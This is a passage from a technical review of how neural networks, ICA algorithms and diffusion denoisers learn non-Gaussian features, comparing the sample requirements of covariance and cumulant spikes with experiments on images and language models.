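Finally, the experiments may not be able to distinguish quadratic from cubic growth in the number of samples needed. If the growth were cubic, the number of samples divided by d² would double each time d doubled. Over a narrow range of small dimensions, a shift of this size is easy to confuse with differences between runs. The experiments are stronger evidence that networks outperform random features than that the networks' sample requirement grows exactly as d².

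### Later tests with depth and adjustable cumulants

Learning the first layer removes only some of the limits of fixed features. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) compared a quadratic kernel with two-layer and three-layer networks on labels that depend on the input through a hierarchy of features. Two-layer networks had a clearly lower test error than the kernel because they reduced the problem from d dimensions to about √d. But within those √d dimensions they still behaved like random features, and their error did not fall below that of the best fourth-order approximation. Three-layer networks did better because they could also learn non-linear features. With a single spike, the reduction leaves only one dimension, so a second learned layer should matter much less.

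Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, built a data model whose cumulants are adjustable. They start from Gaussian numbers z and apply a sum of Hermite polynomials to each:

c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + c₃h₃(z) + …

With only c₀ and c₁, the result is Gaussian. Adding c₂ makes it skewed and also changes its kurtosis. Adding c₃ instead changes the kurtosis but leaves the distribution symmetric around its mean. The coefficients therefore don't each control a single cumulant, but one can solve for the values that give a desired combination. Üre and colleagues state that a solution always exists, but there is none for an excess kurtosis of −2, because that requires a variable with only two values and no polynomial in a Gaussian variable is limited to two values.

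They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units to separate such data from standard Gaussian noise, using 128 latent dimensions and polynomials up to order three. They tested it on both the non-Gaussian data and Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The network first learned from the mean and covariance, and only later used the higher-order cumulants to improve on the non-Gaussian data. It learned in the same sequence when the data came from a generator trained on T-shirt pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

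This experiment is much easier than finding a cumulant spike. In the synthetic version, every coordinate is non-Gaussian, as in classical ICA with d sources. With c₀ = 0.4, the class means are also about 4.5 standard deviations of the noise apart in 128 dimensions, so a linear classifier already makes few errors. Üre and colleagues did not include random features or measure how the number of samples needed grows with d. Their model could be used for such a test if the non-Gaussian class were first centred and whitened, so that only higher-order cumulants distinguished it from noise.

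## When does other structure in the data make the hidden feature easy to find?

The d² barrier applies to a feature that is unrelated to anything else in the data. If the latent variable along the spike depends on the latent variable of an easier feature, an efficient algorithm can find the easier feature first and use it to find the spike. Order d samples, up to logarithmic factors, often suffice for this.

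### A model with two spikes

Bardone and Goldt study this effect in the mixed cumulant model, which adds a second spike u to the spiked cumulant model:

x = √β_u λ u + S(√β_v ν v + z)

Here u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, λ is a standard Gaussian number, and ν is again a coin flip. The whitening matrix S acts only along v, so the variance along u is 1 + β_u. PCA can therefore find u from order d samples, but not v.

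If λ and ν are independent, u does not help find v. A single neuron trained by online stochastic gradient descent with small steps to separate these data from pure noise still needs about d³ samples to find v.

Now suppose ν is the sign of λ, which gives them a correlation of about 0.80. The spikes are still orthogonal, and the vector u on its own contains no information about v. But a sample's position along u now predicts the sign of its position along v.

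### How correlation changes the search

Let α_u = w·u and α_v = w·v be the neuron's overlaps with the two spikes. While both are small, the leading terms of the average dynamics are

dα_u/dt = aα_u + bα_v

dα_v/dt = bα_u + cα_v³ − aα_u²α_v

The constant a comes from the extra variance along u, c from the kurtosis along v, and b from the correlation between the latent variables λ and ν. If λ and ν are independent, b is zero.

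Without correlation, α_u grows exponentially, but only the cubic term makes α_v grow. The last term pushes α_v back towards zero, because w has a fixed length and its component along v shrinks as it turns towards u. Bardone and Goldt note that α_v might then never escape from near zero.

Correlation adds a term proportional to α_u to the growth rate of α_v. At d = 100, both overlaps start near 0.1, so the new term is about 0.1b and the cubic term about 0.001c. In general, the new term is larger by a factor of order d. Both overlaps then reach a fixed size in a time proportional to log d, and the neuron needs only about d(log d)² samples to find both spikes. The correlation can be weak, as long as it doesn't shrink with d. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* proves a similar speed-up for a simple denoiser.

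The theorem assumes that α_u and α_v start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs when the correlation is positive. If the signs are opposite, each overlap at first pushes the other towards zero, and Bardone and Goldt suspect that the same-sign requirement could be fundamental for a single neuron. But in the two equations, a weighted sum of α_u and α_v grows exponentially unless it starts very close to zero, so opposite signs probably cause only a delay in most runs. Their wide two-layer networks did not have this problem, probably because some hidden units always start with matching signs.

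The d and d³ sample counts also come from different step sizes. The fast result, for correlated latent variables, uses a step size δ of about 1/log d. For independent latent variables, the theorem at that step size rules out success only up to about d(log d)² samples, because beyond that the noise is too large for the proof to control. At a common step size of 1/(d log d), the counts are about d²(log d)² samples with correlation and at least d³ without it, which is still a large difference but smaller than the one between d and d³.

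### Is the speed-up just PCA?

Correlation between the latent variables makes v partly visible in the covariance matrix. With β_u = 5, β_v = 10 and ν = sign(λ), the covariance between u·x and v·x is 1.70. The leading eigenvector then has an overlap of 0.96 with u and 0.29 with v. PCA alone therefore weakly recovers v from order d samples. The linear terms in the overlap equations describe a neuron moving towards this eigenvector.

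Bardone and Goldt tested whether their two-layer networks learned anything beyond the covariance by evaluating them on both the real task and Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. A network that uses only the mean and covariance performs equally well on both. When the latent variables were correlated, the two test errors separated after about 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million without the correlation.

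The networks thus began to use non-Gaussian information about a hundred times sooner, probably because the covariance gives some hidden units a fixed overlap with v, which makes the higher-order cumulants easy to use. PCA supplies this initial overlap, but the rest of the learning uses non-Gaussian information.

Correlation also removed the long plateau in the test error, making the curve look much more like that of the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It is therefore plausible that real images have correlated latent variables, though a smooth curve could have other causes.

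### Dependence without correlation

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* studies a case where the covariance no longer helps find v. The latent variables λ and ν are dependent but uncorrelated, so E[λν] = 0 and PCA cannot detect v. The paper drops β_u and β_v and uses the variances of λ and ν to set the signal strengths.

It classifies the dependence by a correlation exponent, the smallest k for which E[λᵏν] is not zero. The exponent is 1 when λ and ν are correlated. In the main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν equals +√2 when |λ| is above 0.674 and −√2 otherwise, so each value of ν has probability 1/2. Although λ determines ν completely, E[λν] is zero because the contributions from positive and negative values of λ cancel. The exponent is 2 because E[λ²ν] is about 1.21.

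A short calculation shows why this dependence is so useful. Suppose we already know u. We can weight each sample by (u·x)² − 2, which has mean zero, and average:

average of [(u·x)² − 2] x = 0.70 v

The weighted average points along v, so finding v is as easy as estimating a mean. The sampling error has length about √(8d/n), which is small once n is a large enough multiple of d. At d = 2,000 and n = 200,000, the estimate has an overlap of about 0.93 with v. If v were isolated, the eigenvector method would start to work only at about 10 million samples, because v has an excess kurtosis of −0.89.

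In effect, u·x serves as the label that ICA otherwise lacks.

### The threshold for finding both spikes

In practice, an algorithm has to learn u and v from the same data. The paper analyses approximate message passing (AMP), which alternates between estimating each sample's latent variables and estimating the spikes. A correction term at each step removes the direct influence of the previous estimate. AMP uses the exact distribution of λ and ν, so it is mainly a benchmark. Theorists often treat its performance as the best an efficient algorithm can achieve.

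For any finite exponent of at least 2, AMP finds both spikes when

n/d > 1/E[λ²]²

Weak recovery of v becomes possible at the same sample size at which PCA starts to find u. In the main example, this threshold is n = d. Correlation between the latent variables lowers it slightly because the covariance then contains more information. In the correlated example with β_u = 5 and β_v = 10, the threshold falls from 0.040d to 0.033d.

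The order of events in AMP resembles the calculation with known u. At first only the overlap with u grows. Let q_u and q_v be the squared overlaps with the two spikes. If q_u is small and q_v is zero, the next step gives approximately

q_v = (n/d) E[λᵏν]² q_uᵏ / [k! (1 + E[ν²])]

where k is the correlation exponent. For the main example with n = 1.5d, a value of q_u = 0.1 leads to q_v of about 0.004. This is small, but it doesn't shrink with d. A larger exponent makes the first value of q_v smaller without moving the threshold.

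The paper derives these results with methods from statistical physics, including the replica method, which has a good record in such problems but is not rigorous. In simulations at d = 10,000, AMP closely matched the predicted performance of the best possible estimator. This suggests that the main example has no statistical-to-computational gap.

### Which autoencoders find the hidden spike?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it. The simplest version has one hidden unit and uses the same unit vector w to compress and to reconstruct:

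x̂ = w σ(w·x)

Here σ is the activation function. Expanding the squared error |x − x̂|² gives |x|² plus

G(w·x), with G(s) = σ(s)² − 2sσ(s)

Since |x|² doesn't depend on w, training the autoencoder amounts to minimising the average of a contrast function, as in ICA. With a linear activation, σ(s) = s, the contrast is −s² and the autoencoder performs PCA.

For other activations, the leading terms near a random start are

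dα_u/dt ≈ Aα_u

dα_v/dt ≈ B₂α_u² + B₃α_u³

along with a term proportional to α_u²α_v. B₂ is proportional to E[λ²ν] times the third Hermite coefficient of G, and B₃ to E[λ³ν] times the fourth. If A is positive and B₂ or B₃ is not zero, α_u grows exponentially and α_v follows once α_u is no longer small. The paper proves this for gradient descent with infinite data and infinitely small steps. It predicts, without a proof, that online stochastic gradient descent would need about d log d samples.

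The ReLU activation succeeds at exponent 2. Its contrast is −s² for positive s and 0 for negative s. This asymmetry gives it a third Hermite coefficient of about −0.80, so B₂ is not zero.

But tanh fails on the main example because its contrast is even. Changing the sign of λ leaves the joint distribution of λ and ν unchanged, so an even contrast has the same average for α_v and −α_v. The slope of this average at α_v = 0 is therefore zero, so nothing moves the network towards v, however well it learns u.

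| Activation | Finds u | Finds v at exponent 2 | Finds v at exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | can fail |
| tanh | yes | can fail | yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | yes | yes | yes |

The outcomes for ReLU and tanh are reversed at exponent 3, where the fourth Hermite coefficient matters. This coefficient is zero for ReLU because the even part of its contrast is −s²/2, which measures only variance. For the quadratic activation, A has the opposite sign, so it cannot even find u quickly. The successes in the table assume that w has length 1, and some can become failures at other lengths.

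The paper also reports training these autoencoders on fixed data sets at d = 2,000, with n a small multiple of d. For exponent 2, autoencoders with ReLU and ELU activations found v, while those with linear and rescaled tanh activations did not. ReLU and ELU needed somewhat more data than the linear activation to find u. With ordinary tanh, the training loss differed from the theoretical prediction when n was well below d, perhaps because the loss has many competing minima.

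### Lower loss, worse feature

The linear autoencoder always has the lowest reconstruction loss on both training and test data, even though it does not find v. This is because every reconstruction wσ(w·x) lies on the line through w, and the linear autoencoder returns the point on that line closest to x, which is w(w·x). A linear autoencoder therefore reconstructs at least as well as any non-linear one with the same w.

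The differences are also tiny. In the main example at d = 2,000, the average of |x|² is 2,001, and the best possible one-unit autoencoder reduces the error by only 2. Almost all of the loss is noise that no single unit could reproduce.

The paper also tested the learned features by using them to predict the sign of v·x. The linear feature did no better than chance, while the non-linear features that had found v made far fewer errors. The reported error rates are for classifying averages of about 50 inputs with the same label, which is much easier than classifying single inputs.

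Using the test loss to choose a non-linear network's activation or number of hidden units would also have led to a worse feature. ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU but predicted the labels better once there were enough samples. Adding a second hidden unit lowered the test loss but slightly reduced the best overlap with the spikes.

A high loss is not a good sign in itself, because the labels depend on v by design and a task based on u would favour the linear autoencoder. Reconstruction loss measures how much variance a feature captures, so it is a reliable guide only if the later task depends on high-variance directions. Otherwise one has to test the features on the task itself.

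### What the shortcut requires

The gap between d and d² applies to an isolated feature and can disappear when that feature depends on an easier one. This is consistent with the lower bounds for the spiked cumulant model, which assume that every direction other than v contains only independent Gaussian noise.

The easier feature must also remain easy to find, but complete whitening would remove the extra variance along u that makes it so. In the example with ν = sign(λ), all third-order cumulants are zero by symmetry, so after whitening the earlier counting argument would again give a threshold of d². In the main example with exponent 2, a third-order cumulant remains and the threshold would be about d^1.5. ICA programs usually whiten the data first, so they can discard the information that would make the search easy. Keeping the leading eigenvectors from before whitening would avoid this.

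Supervised learning has similar shortcuts. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024) describes labels that combine an easy function of one projection, z₁, with the sign of a product of three projections, z₁z₂z₃. By itself, this sign is hard to learn from order d samples. But once the algorithm has learned z₁, it only needs to learn the sign of z₂z₃, which is easy.

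The order of learning can also matter. Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model*, studied a noisy matrix and a noisy three-index tensor that share one hidden vector. The tensor alone is hard to decode at noise levels where the matrix is easy, but AMP can use the shared vector to recover both. Minimising the two losses together worked much worse, because the tensor's loss interfered with learning the matrix. Applying PCA to the matrix first, then using the result to decode the tensor, restored the best threshold. In the mixed cumulant model, a single neuron learns in a suitable order without special design, because its overlap with u drives the growth of its overlap with v.

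λ and ν can be dependent even when the correlation exponent is infinite. The paper gives the example ν = |λ|ξ, where ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of λ. Here λ determines the size of ν but gives no information about its sign, so E[λᵏν] is zero for every k. The threshold formula for AMP doesn't apply in such cases, and the paper leaves them to future work.

This particular example may still be easy. Suppose again that we know u, and let λ be a standard Gaussian. The average of [(u·x)² − 2]xxᵀ is then 1 along v and 0 along every direction orthogonal to both spikes. An eigenvector computation should therefore find v from order d samples, though possibly with a larger constant than at a finite exponent. This calculation doesn't establish whether AMP or an autoencoder would find v without being given u, or which other forms of dependence are strong enough to remove the gap.

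## Do diffusion models learn simple statistics before higher-order ones?

In experiments, diffusion models learn the mean and covariance of their training images first and higher-order structure later. Image classifiers and language models learn in a similar order. One possible reason is that, in theory, a simple denoiser needs nearly d samples to learn a covariance spike and about d³ to learn an isolated cumulant spike. But other mechanisms can produce the same order, and real networks start using higher-order structure much too early for the d³ law to explain the delay.

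### Testing a denoiser on clones

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, one adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to real images, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Good predictions depend on the statistics of the training images, because the network has to separate patterns typical of images from those typical of noise.

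A clone is an artificial data set that shares only some statistics with the real one. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* uses two Gaussian clones of greyscale CIFAR-10 images, both with the same mean as the real images. The first has identity covariance, and the second has the same covariance as the real images. The experiment trains a U-Net, the usual convolutional network for diffusion models, on real images only and measures its loss on the real images and both clones.

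As in the earlier classification tests on matched Gaussian data, a network that does better on the real images than on the second clone must be using higher-order structure. A linear denoiser would have the same loss on both because its squared error depends only on the data's mean and covariance.

At the start of training, the loss was the same on all three data sets. The loss on the first clone then stopped falling, while the losses on the second clone and the real images kept falling together. Those two losses separated only after about 1,000 training steps, when the network became better at denoising real images than Gaussian ones.

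The experiment gave the same order on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, using 100,000 images reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels. The loss curves were noisier there, probably because of the size of the training steps.

### The diffusion information exponent

To explain this order, the paper analyses a denoiser with a single hidden unit. After a diffusion time t, a noisy input is

x = e⁻ᵗx₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) z

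where x₀ is a clean sample and z is standard Gaussian noise. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. For pure Gaussian noise the score is −x. The denoiser adds a correction along one direction w:

S(x) = −x − σ(w·x)w

Here σ is the activation function, and w has length 1 for now. If the data follow the spiked cumulant model, the true score has exactly this form with w = v and a suitable σ.

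Expanding the squared error, and using integration by parts to remove the noise z, gives a constant plus the average of

G(w·x), with G(s) = sσ(s) + σ(s)²/2 − σ′(s)

Training this denoiser therefore optimizes a contrast function, as does training the one-unit autoencoder of the previous section. With the linear activation σ(s) = −s, the denoiser performs PCA.

The diffusion information exponent k* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the k-th Hermite coefficient of the noisy data's likelihood ratio and the (k − 1)-th Hermite coefficient of the derivative of G are both non-zero. This is the ordinary information exponent for the contrast G, so the earlier theorems on online SGD apply to the overlap α = w·v.

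As in ICA, k* is 2 for a covariance spike and, with a suitable activation, 4 for a cumulant spike.

With both spikes present, as in the mixed cumulant model of the previous section, the results are:

| Feature | Samples for the one-unit denoiser |
|---|---|
| Covariance spike u | d, up to logarithms |
| Cumulant spike v, with independent latent variables | at least order d³ |
| Cumulant spike v, with positively correlated latent variables and starting overlaps of the same sign | d, up to logarithms |

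As in the classification task, the d³ bound in the second row holds only for small enough step sizes. For a cumulant spike alone, the paper also proves that slightly more than d³(log d)² samples are enough. Smoothing the loss should lower this to about d², as it does for ICA.

The noise level has a large effect on the constant but none on the exponent. Noise multiplies the excess kurtosis along the spike by e⁻⁴ᵗ. For a noiseless coin flip, the excess kurtosis falls from −2 to −0.27 at t = 0.5. The search time is inversely proportional to the square of the excess kurtosis, so with a fixed activation it is about 55 times longer at t = 0.5 than at very low noise.

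### Why the weights can collapse to zero

So far w has had length 1, because the algorithm rescales it after every step. Ordinary training does not do this, and without the rescaling a single unit can fail completely.

The reason is easiest to see by comparing the denoiser with the true score, −x − σ*(v·x)v. Up to a constant, the loss is

½|w|² E[σ(w·x)²] − (w·v) E[σ(w·x)σ*(v·x)]

The first term penalizes any correction in the direction w, and the second rewards a correction that agrees with the true one. At a random start, the penalty is of order 1, but the reward is of order α⁴, or about 1/d². Shrinking w to zero therefore removes the penalty and loses almost none of the reward.

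This happens even if σ is exactly the activation in the true score. For a noiseless coin flip, with Δ = 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, that activation is

σ*(s) = (e⁻ᵗ/Δ)[e⁻ᵗs − tanh(e⁻ᵗs/Δ)]

At t = 0.5, d = 100 and α = 0.1, the increase in loss is about 0.011 and the reduction about 0.0000015. The best solution is still w = v, but gradient descent from a random start moves towards w = 0. Rescaling w to length 1 prevents this collapse, so gradient descent can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of w.

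*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* proves that, under certain conditions, the length of w and its overlap with v both shrink towards zero and never exceed their starting values. The theorem assumes that the relative pull towards zero stays above a fixed minimum as w shrinks. For odd activations such as σ*, the formula above implies that this relative pull weakens near zero, so the collapse should be slower than the theorem's exponential decay.

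The paper also reports that the pull changes direction for some activations, such as −tanh(10s)/10, which does not agree with the formula. When w·x is Gaussian, the loss increases with the length of w for every activation. When w has length 1, the pull for −tanh(10s)/10 is about 60 times weaker than for −tanh, but it still points towards zero.

With a covariance spike, the weights can recover from the collapse if the activation is odd and has the right sign. The benefit from extra variance then shrinks as |w|², while the penalty shrinks as |w|⁴, so once w is small enough, the benefit is larger and the weights can grow again. For a cumulant spike, both terms shrink as |w|⁴, so making w smaller does not help.

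### What width and depth change

The paper tested larger networks on a cumulant spike at d = 100, without the length constraint. A two-layer autoencoder with 100 hidden units found the spike with ReLU and squared ReLU activations, but with one hidden unit it made no progress towards finding it. These networks used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The wide networks also succeeded with plain SGD, so their success came from the width rather than the optimiser.

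One suggested explanation is that hidden units repel each other during training, which counteracts the pull towards zero. Alternatively, the unwanted corrections of different units may partly cancel, or the trainable multiple of x in these networks may absorb them. Much less of this cancellation is possible with a single unit.

Deeper networks with tanh or sigmoid activations found the spike, but squared ReLU networks lost this ability as depth increased, probably because repeated squaring made their activations explode. The paper suggests that early layers may reverse the pull by rescaling the input. Rescaling cannot reverse the pull for a single unit, so deep tanh networks probably succeed for another reason.

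### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

The idea that networks learn simple things first predates the clone tests. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found in classification experiments that a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement in the first passes through the data.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, shifted attention from the function a network computes to the statistics it uses. They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on clones of CIFAR-10 and tested it on real images. In one clone, the images in each class were drawn from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance. For about the first 50 steps of training, a network trained on this clone was as accurate as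 one trained on real images. With more realistic clones made by two image generators, the accuracies matched for about 1,000 steps in one case and 2,000 in the other.

The experiment separates the covariance from the higher-order cumulants, but does not establish an exact order among those cumulants, because the two generators do not isolate the third and fourth. No clone could isolate them exactly. A distribution with any non-zero cumulant above the second order has infinitely many non-zero cumulants, so a clone cannot match the cumulants up to order four and set the rest to zero.

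Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. They also edited real images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these images to the class whose statistics they matched, versus 10% expected by chance. The effect weakened later, when the networks relied more on higher-order structure.

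### The same order in language models

In text, the frequencies of short word sequences correspond to low-order moments. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so a unigram is a single word and a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. Belrose and colleagues prove that if each word is coded as a vector with a single 1, the moments of a text distribution are exactly its n-gram frequencies, including those of sequences with gaps.

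The Pythia language models were tested on random text that matched real text only in its unigram or bigram frequencies. The loss on unigram text reached its first minimum before the loss on bigram text. Both losses then rose as the models learned more complex patterns. In the larger models, they later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier words.

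In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made clones of a collection of children's stories that limit how many words can interact at once. They trained a standard language model on the original stories and tested it on the clones. The loss stopped improving after about 10,000 steps on the clone with interactions among at most three words, and after about 30,000 steps on the clone with at most nine. On the clone with up to 33, it was still improving after 100,000 steps.

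The order does not seem to depend on the details of the model. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two non-transformer architectures. In all of the models, predictions resembled unigram frequencies first, then bigram frequencies, and so on up to 5-grams.

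### Does computational hardness cause this order?

A large difference in sample complexity is enough to make a model learn one feature before another. If one feature takes d samples and another takes d³, the model will learn the first one earlier when d is large. But observing this order does not show that the difference in sample complexity caused it.

The diffusion experiment is evidence against the d³ law. Greyscale CIFAR-10 images have d = 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion. The U-Net processed 100 images per step and had processed only about 100,000 when it began to use higher-order structure. The paper notes that even a d² requirement would not fully account for such an early separation, and suggests that higher-order structure in real images, unlike in the single-spike model, is not isolated from the covariance.

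Learning may also be easier for a U-Net than the number of pixels suggests. The network applies the same small filters at every position, so one image provides about a thousand overlapping patches, each of much lower dimension than the whole image. The theory for a fully connected unit does not account for this.

Differences in variance can cause a model to learn some directions before others even when data is plentiful. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solved the training of linear denoisers given the exact mean and covariance. The time to learn a direction is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. Linear denoisers cannot use higher-order structure, so this result covers only the order in which they learn parts of the covariance. The same effect could still delay the learning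 of higher-order structure that lies in fine, low-variance details. However, the convolutional U-Nets that Wang and Pehlevan tested learned many directions almost simultaneously, so variance alone may not explain the clone results either.

Belrose and colleagues explain this differently, using a Taylor expansion of the loss around the average input. Each term is a moment of the data multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial. If the derivatives are well behaved at the start of training, the low-order terms dominate and the network responds to them first. This argument involves no sample threshold, but it is only a heuristic. Refinetti and colleagues note that a related expansion, in the network's weights, breaks down early in training, whereas the agreement with their best clone lasted much longer.

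*Position* (2026), an essay on the science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be of low order in natural data. This is especially plausible for text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples, so most triples are much rarer than most pairs. This limit is statistical rather than computational, because learning the frequencies of triples takes more text even with unlimited computation.

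Experiments that change the data can separate some of these explanations. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* splits images into waves. If shifting an image does not change its statistics, the amplitudes of the waves determine the covariance, and their phases contain only higher-order information. In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish photographs of cotton from lace, and was tested on images with the phases swapped between the two classes. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images.

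Setting all amplitudes to 1 removed the covariance information and greatly delayed learning. When both classes instead had the same natural amplitudes, the network learned much sooner, even though only the phases distinguished cotton from lace. The delay in learning higher-order information therefore depends on the covariance of the data and is not inherent to that information.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about how data statistics shape a model, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. For diffusion models, hardness could be tested directly by repeating the clone experiment at several image sizes. Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies d by four. Under a d³ law, the number of images processed before the curves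 separate would grow about 64-fold, provided the higher-order signal stayed equally strong.

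## Do natural images show the same slow start?

Natural images show a slow start, but it is shorter than the single-spike theory predicts. Convolutional networks train for about 1,000 steps before their first-layer filters clearly align with non-Gaussian directions. FastICA makes no progress on image patches when their number n is proportional to their dimension d. It succeeds with order d² patches, although the theory predicts that a single spike requires about d³. This is probably because images contain many non-Gaussian directions and because some of these also have high variance.

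### First-layer filters in convolutional networks

Ricci and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and saved the weights at 50 points during training. For each first-layer filter w, they computed the projections w·x of random ImageNet patches x, rescaled them to variance 1 and measured their excess kurtosis, which they then averaged over filters.

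In all three networks, the average was near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levelled off. Snapshots of AlexNet show rough Gabor filters forming during the same period and sharpening later. A Gabor filter is a short piece of a wave that fades out on all sides, so it responds to edges of one orientation in one place.

The delay resembles a search phase, but its length is weak evidence about which power of d the required number of samples grows with. An AlexNet filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so d = 363, d² is about 130,000 and d³ is about 48 million. By step 1,000 the network has processed 128,000 images, applying each filter at about 3,000 overlapping positions per image. That is roughly d² samples if we count images, but several times d³ if we count patches.

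The measurement also does not show that the networks learn by searching for non-Gaussian projections. They minimise classification error, and an edge filter has heavy-tailed outputs on photographs however it arose, because most patches contain no matching edge and a few contain a strong one. Part of the rise could even be unrelated to edges. A random filter mostly measures average brightness, but if its weights sum to zero, its outputs depend on the contrast of the patch, which varies so much between patches that almost any such filter has heavy tails. Comparing the learned filters with random ones whose weights sum to zero would separate the two effects.

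### FastICA on image patches

Ricci and colleagues also ran FastICA on whitened ImageNet patches of several sizes, using the exponential contrast. They tracked the loss on test patches and compared it with the average over twenty random starts. With n = 2d, the loss stayed close to its starting value. With n = 2d², it clearly improved from the start. For 16 × 16 pixel patches, these sample sizes are 512 and about 131,000, whereas d³ is about 17 million.

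The flat curve at n = 2d may reflect overfitting rather than a search phase. With so few samples, even pure noise has projections that look non-Gaussian, so FastICA may have converged to a direction that is non-Gaussian only in the training patches. The loss on those patches would show whether it did.

Third-order cumulants do not explain FastICA's success at 2d² samples, although Ricci and colleagues considered them first. These cumulants are non-zero in real images, and an information exponent of 3 would make d² samples a plausible threshold, but FastICA's even contrast functions cannot use odd cumulants. The simulation with a skewed latent variable confirmed this. A heavy-tailed Laplace latent variable did not change the sample requirement much either, though it made the results fluctuate more at finite d.

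They favour the explanation that images are more strongly non-Gaussian than the model. To measure this, they used Gabor filters found by FastICA as stand-ins for the spike, and divided the fourth moment of test patches along these filters by the fourth moment along random directions. The theoretical values in the table assume whitened data and large d.

| Data | Fourth-moment ratio |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 |
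| Coin-flip latent variable, β = 10 | 0.45 |
| Laplace latent variable, β = 10 | 1.83 |
| Laplace latent variable, no noise | 2 |
| ImageNet patches | tends to a value above 2 |

The ratio improves on raw kurtosis by cancelling contrast differences that affect all directions equally. But for images it converges slowly as the patches get wider, so Ricci and colleagues suspect that finite-size effects also help FastICA.

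Strong non-Gaussianity alone is unlikely to be enough for FastICA to escape from a typical start. By the earlier growth calculation, escaping with 2d² samples at d = 256 would take an excess kurtosis of about 56, which means a kurtosis about 20 times that of a Gaussian. The required excess kurtosis grows as √d.

A second difference from the model, which may matter more, is that images have many non-Gaussian directions and FastICA only has to find one. If there were 256 orthogonal ones at d = 256, the one closest to the starting point would typically have three times the overlap of a single random direction. Since the required n is proportional to 1/α⁴, it would fall by a factor of about 80. With an excess kurtosis of 5 along each direction, FastICA would then need about 200,000 patches, which is close to 2d². If this explanation is right, the requirement still grows almost as d³, so 2d² patches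 should stop being enough as patch size increases.

### High variance as a shortcut

The Gabor filters in the ratio measurement came from only 2d to 5d patches. FastICA could find them with so few patches because it searched only the 50 leading principal components. In another experiment, Ricci and colleagues reduced 64 × 64 patches to 600 components and ran ICA with online stochastic gradient descent on 100,000 of the reduced patches. This also produced Gabor filters, although 100,000 is only about 24d and less than 600². Some of the non-Gaussian directions in images must therefore lie largely among the high-variance directions. Ricci and colleagues give this as their main explanation in the abstract of a 2025 talk.

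Neural networks trained on unwhitened images can use these variance differences directly. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* repeated its cotton-and-lace experiment with a ResNet18 on ten broad ImageNet classes. Learning again started later without the variance differences, and sooner when every image had the same average wave amplitudes.

The paper's theory puts the signal in the phase of a single wave, and its proof of a cubic sample requirement assumes that all waves have the same variance. In photographs, the variance of a few low-frequency waves grows with d. If the informative wave has variance λ, its contribution to the loss at a random start is of order λ²α⁴, or λ²/d². When λ is of order √d, the contribution is of order 1/d, the same as for an information exponent of 2.

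The paper therefore conjectures that on the order of d samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough in this case. It does not calculate the effect of random fluctuations, which a proof would require. In a simulation at d = 300 with six high-variance waves, a single neuron first aligned with all six and later dropped the five that did not help with the task.

This shortcut cannot explain why FastICA succeeded with 2d² whitened patches, because whitening makes all variances equal.

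### Why one spike cannot produce localised filters

Everything so far concerns how quickly an algorithm finds a feature. The spiked cumulant model doesn't predict what the feature looks like, because v can be any unit vector. If a modeller chose a Gabor filter as v, a good algorithm would recover it, but only because the modeller had built it into the data.

A single spike also conflicts with the fact that an edge can appear anywhere in an image. Suppose the statistics do not change when all pixels shift by one position and those that leave one side re-enter on the other. If v is the only non-Gaussian direction, shifting v must give either v or −v. The entries of v are then either all equal or equal in magnitude with signs that alternate from pixel to pixel, so v cannot be localised. A model of localised filters needs many non-Gaussian directions, at least one for each position.

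### Artificial images with edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, built such a model in two steps:

1. Draw a Gaussian image z in which nearby pixels are correlated and every position has the same statistics.
2. Multiply each pixel by a gain g and apply a function that levels off at −1 and +1. Then rescale the pixels to variance 1.

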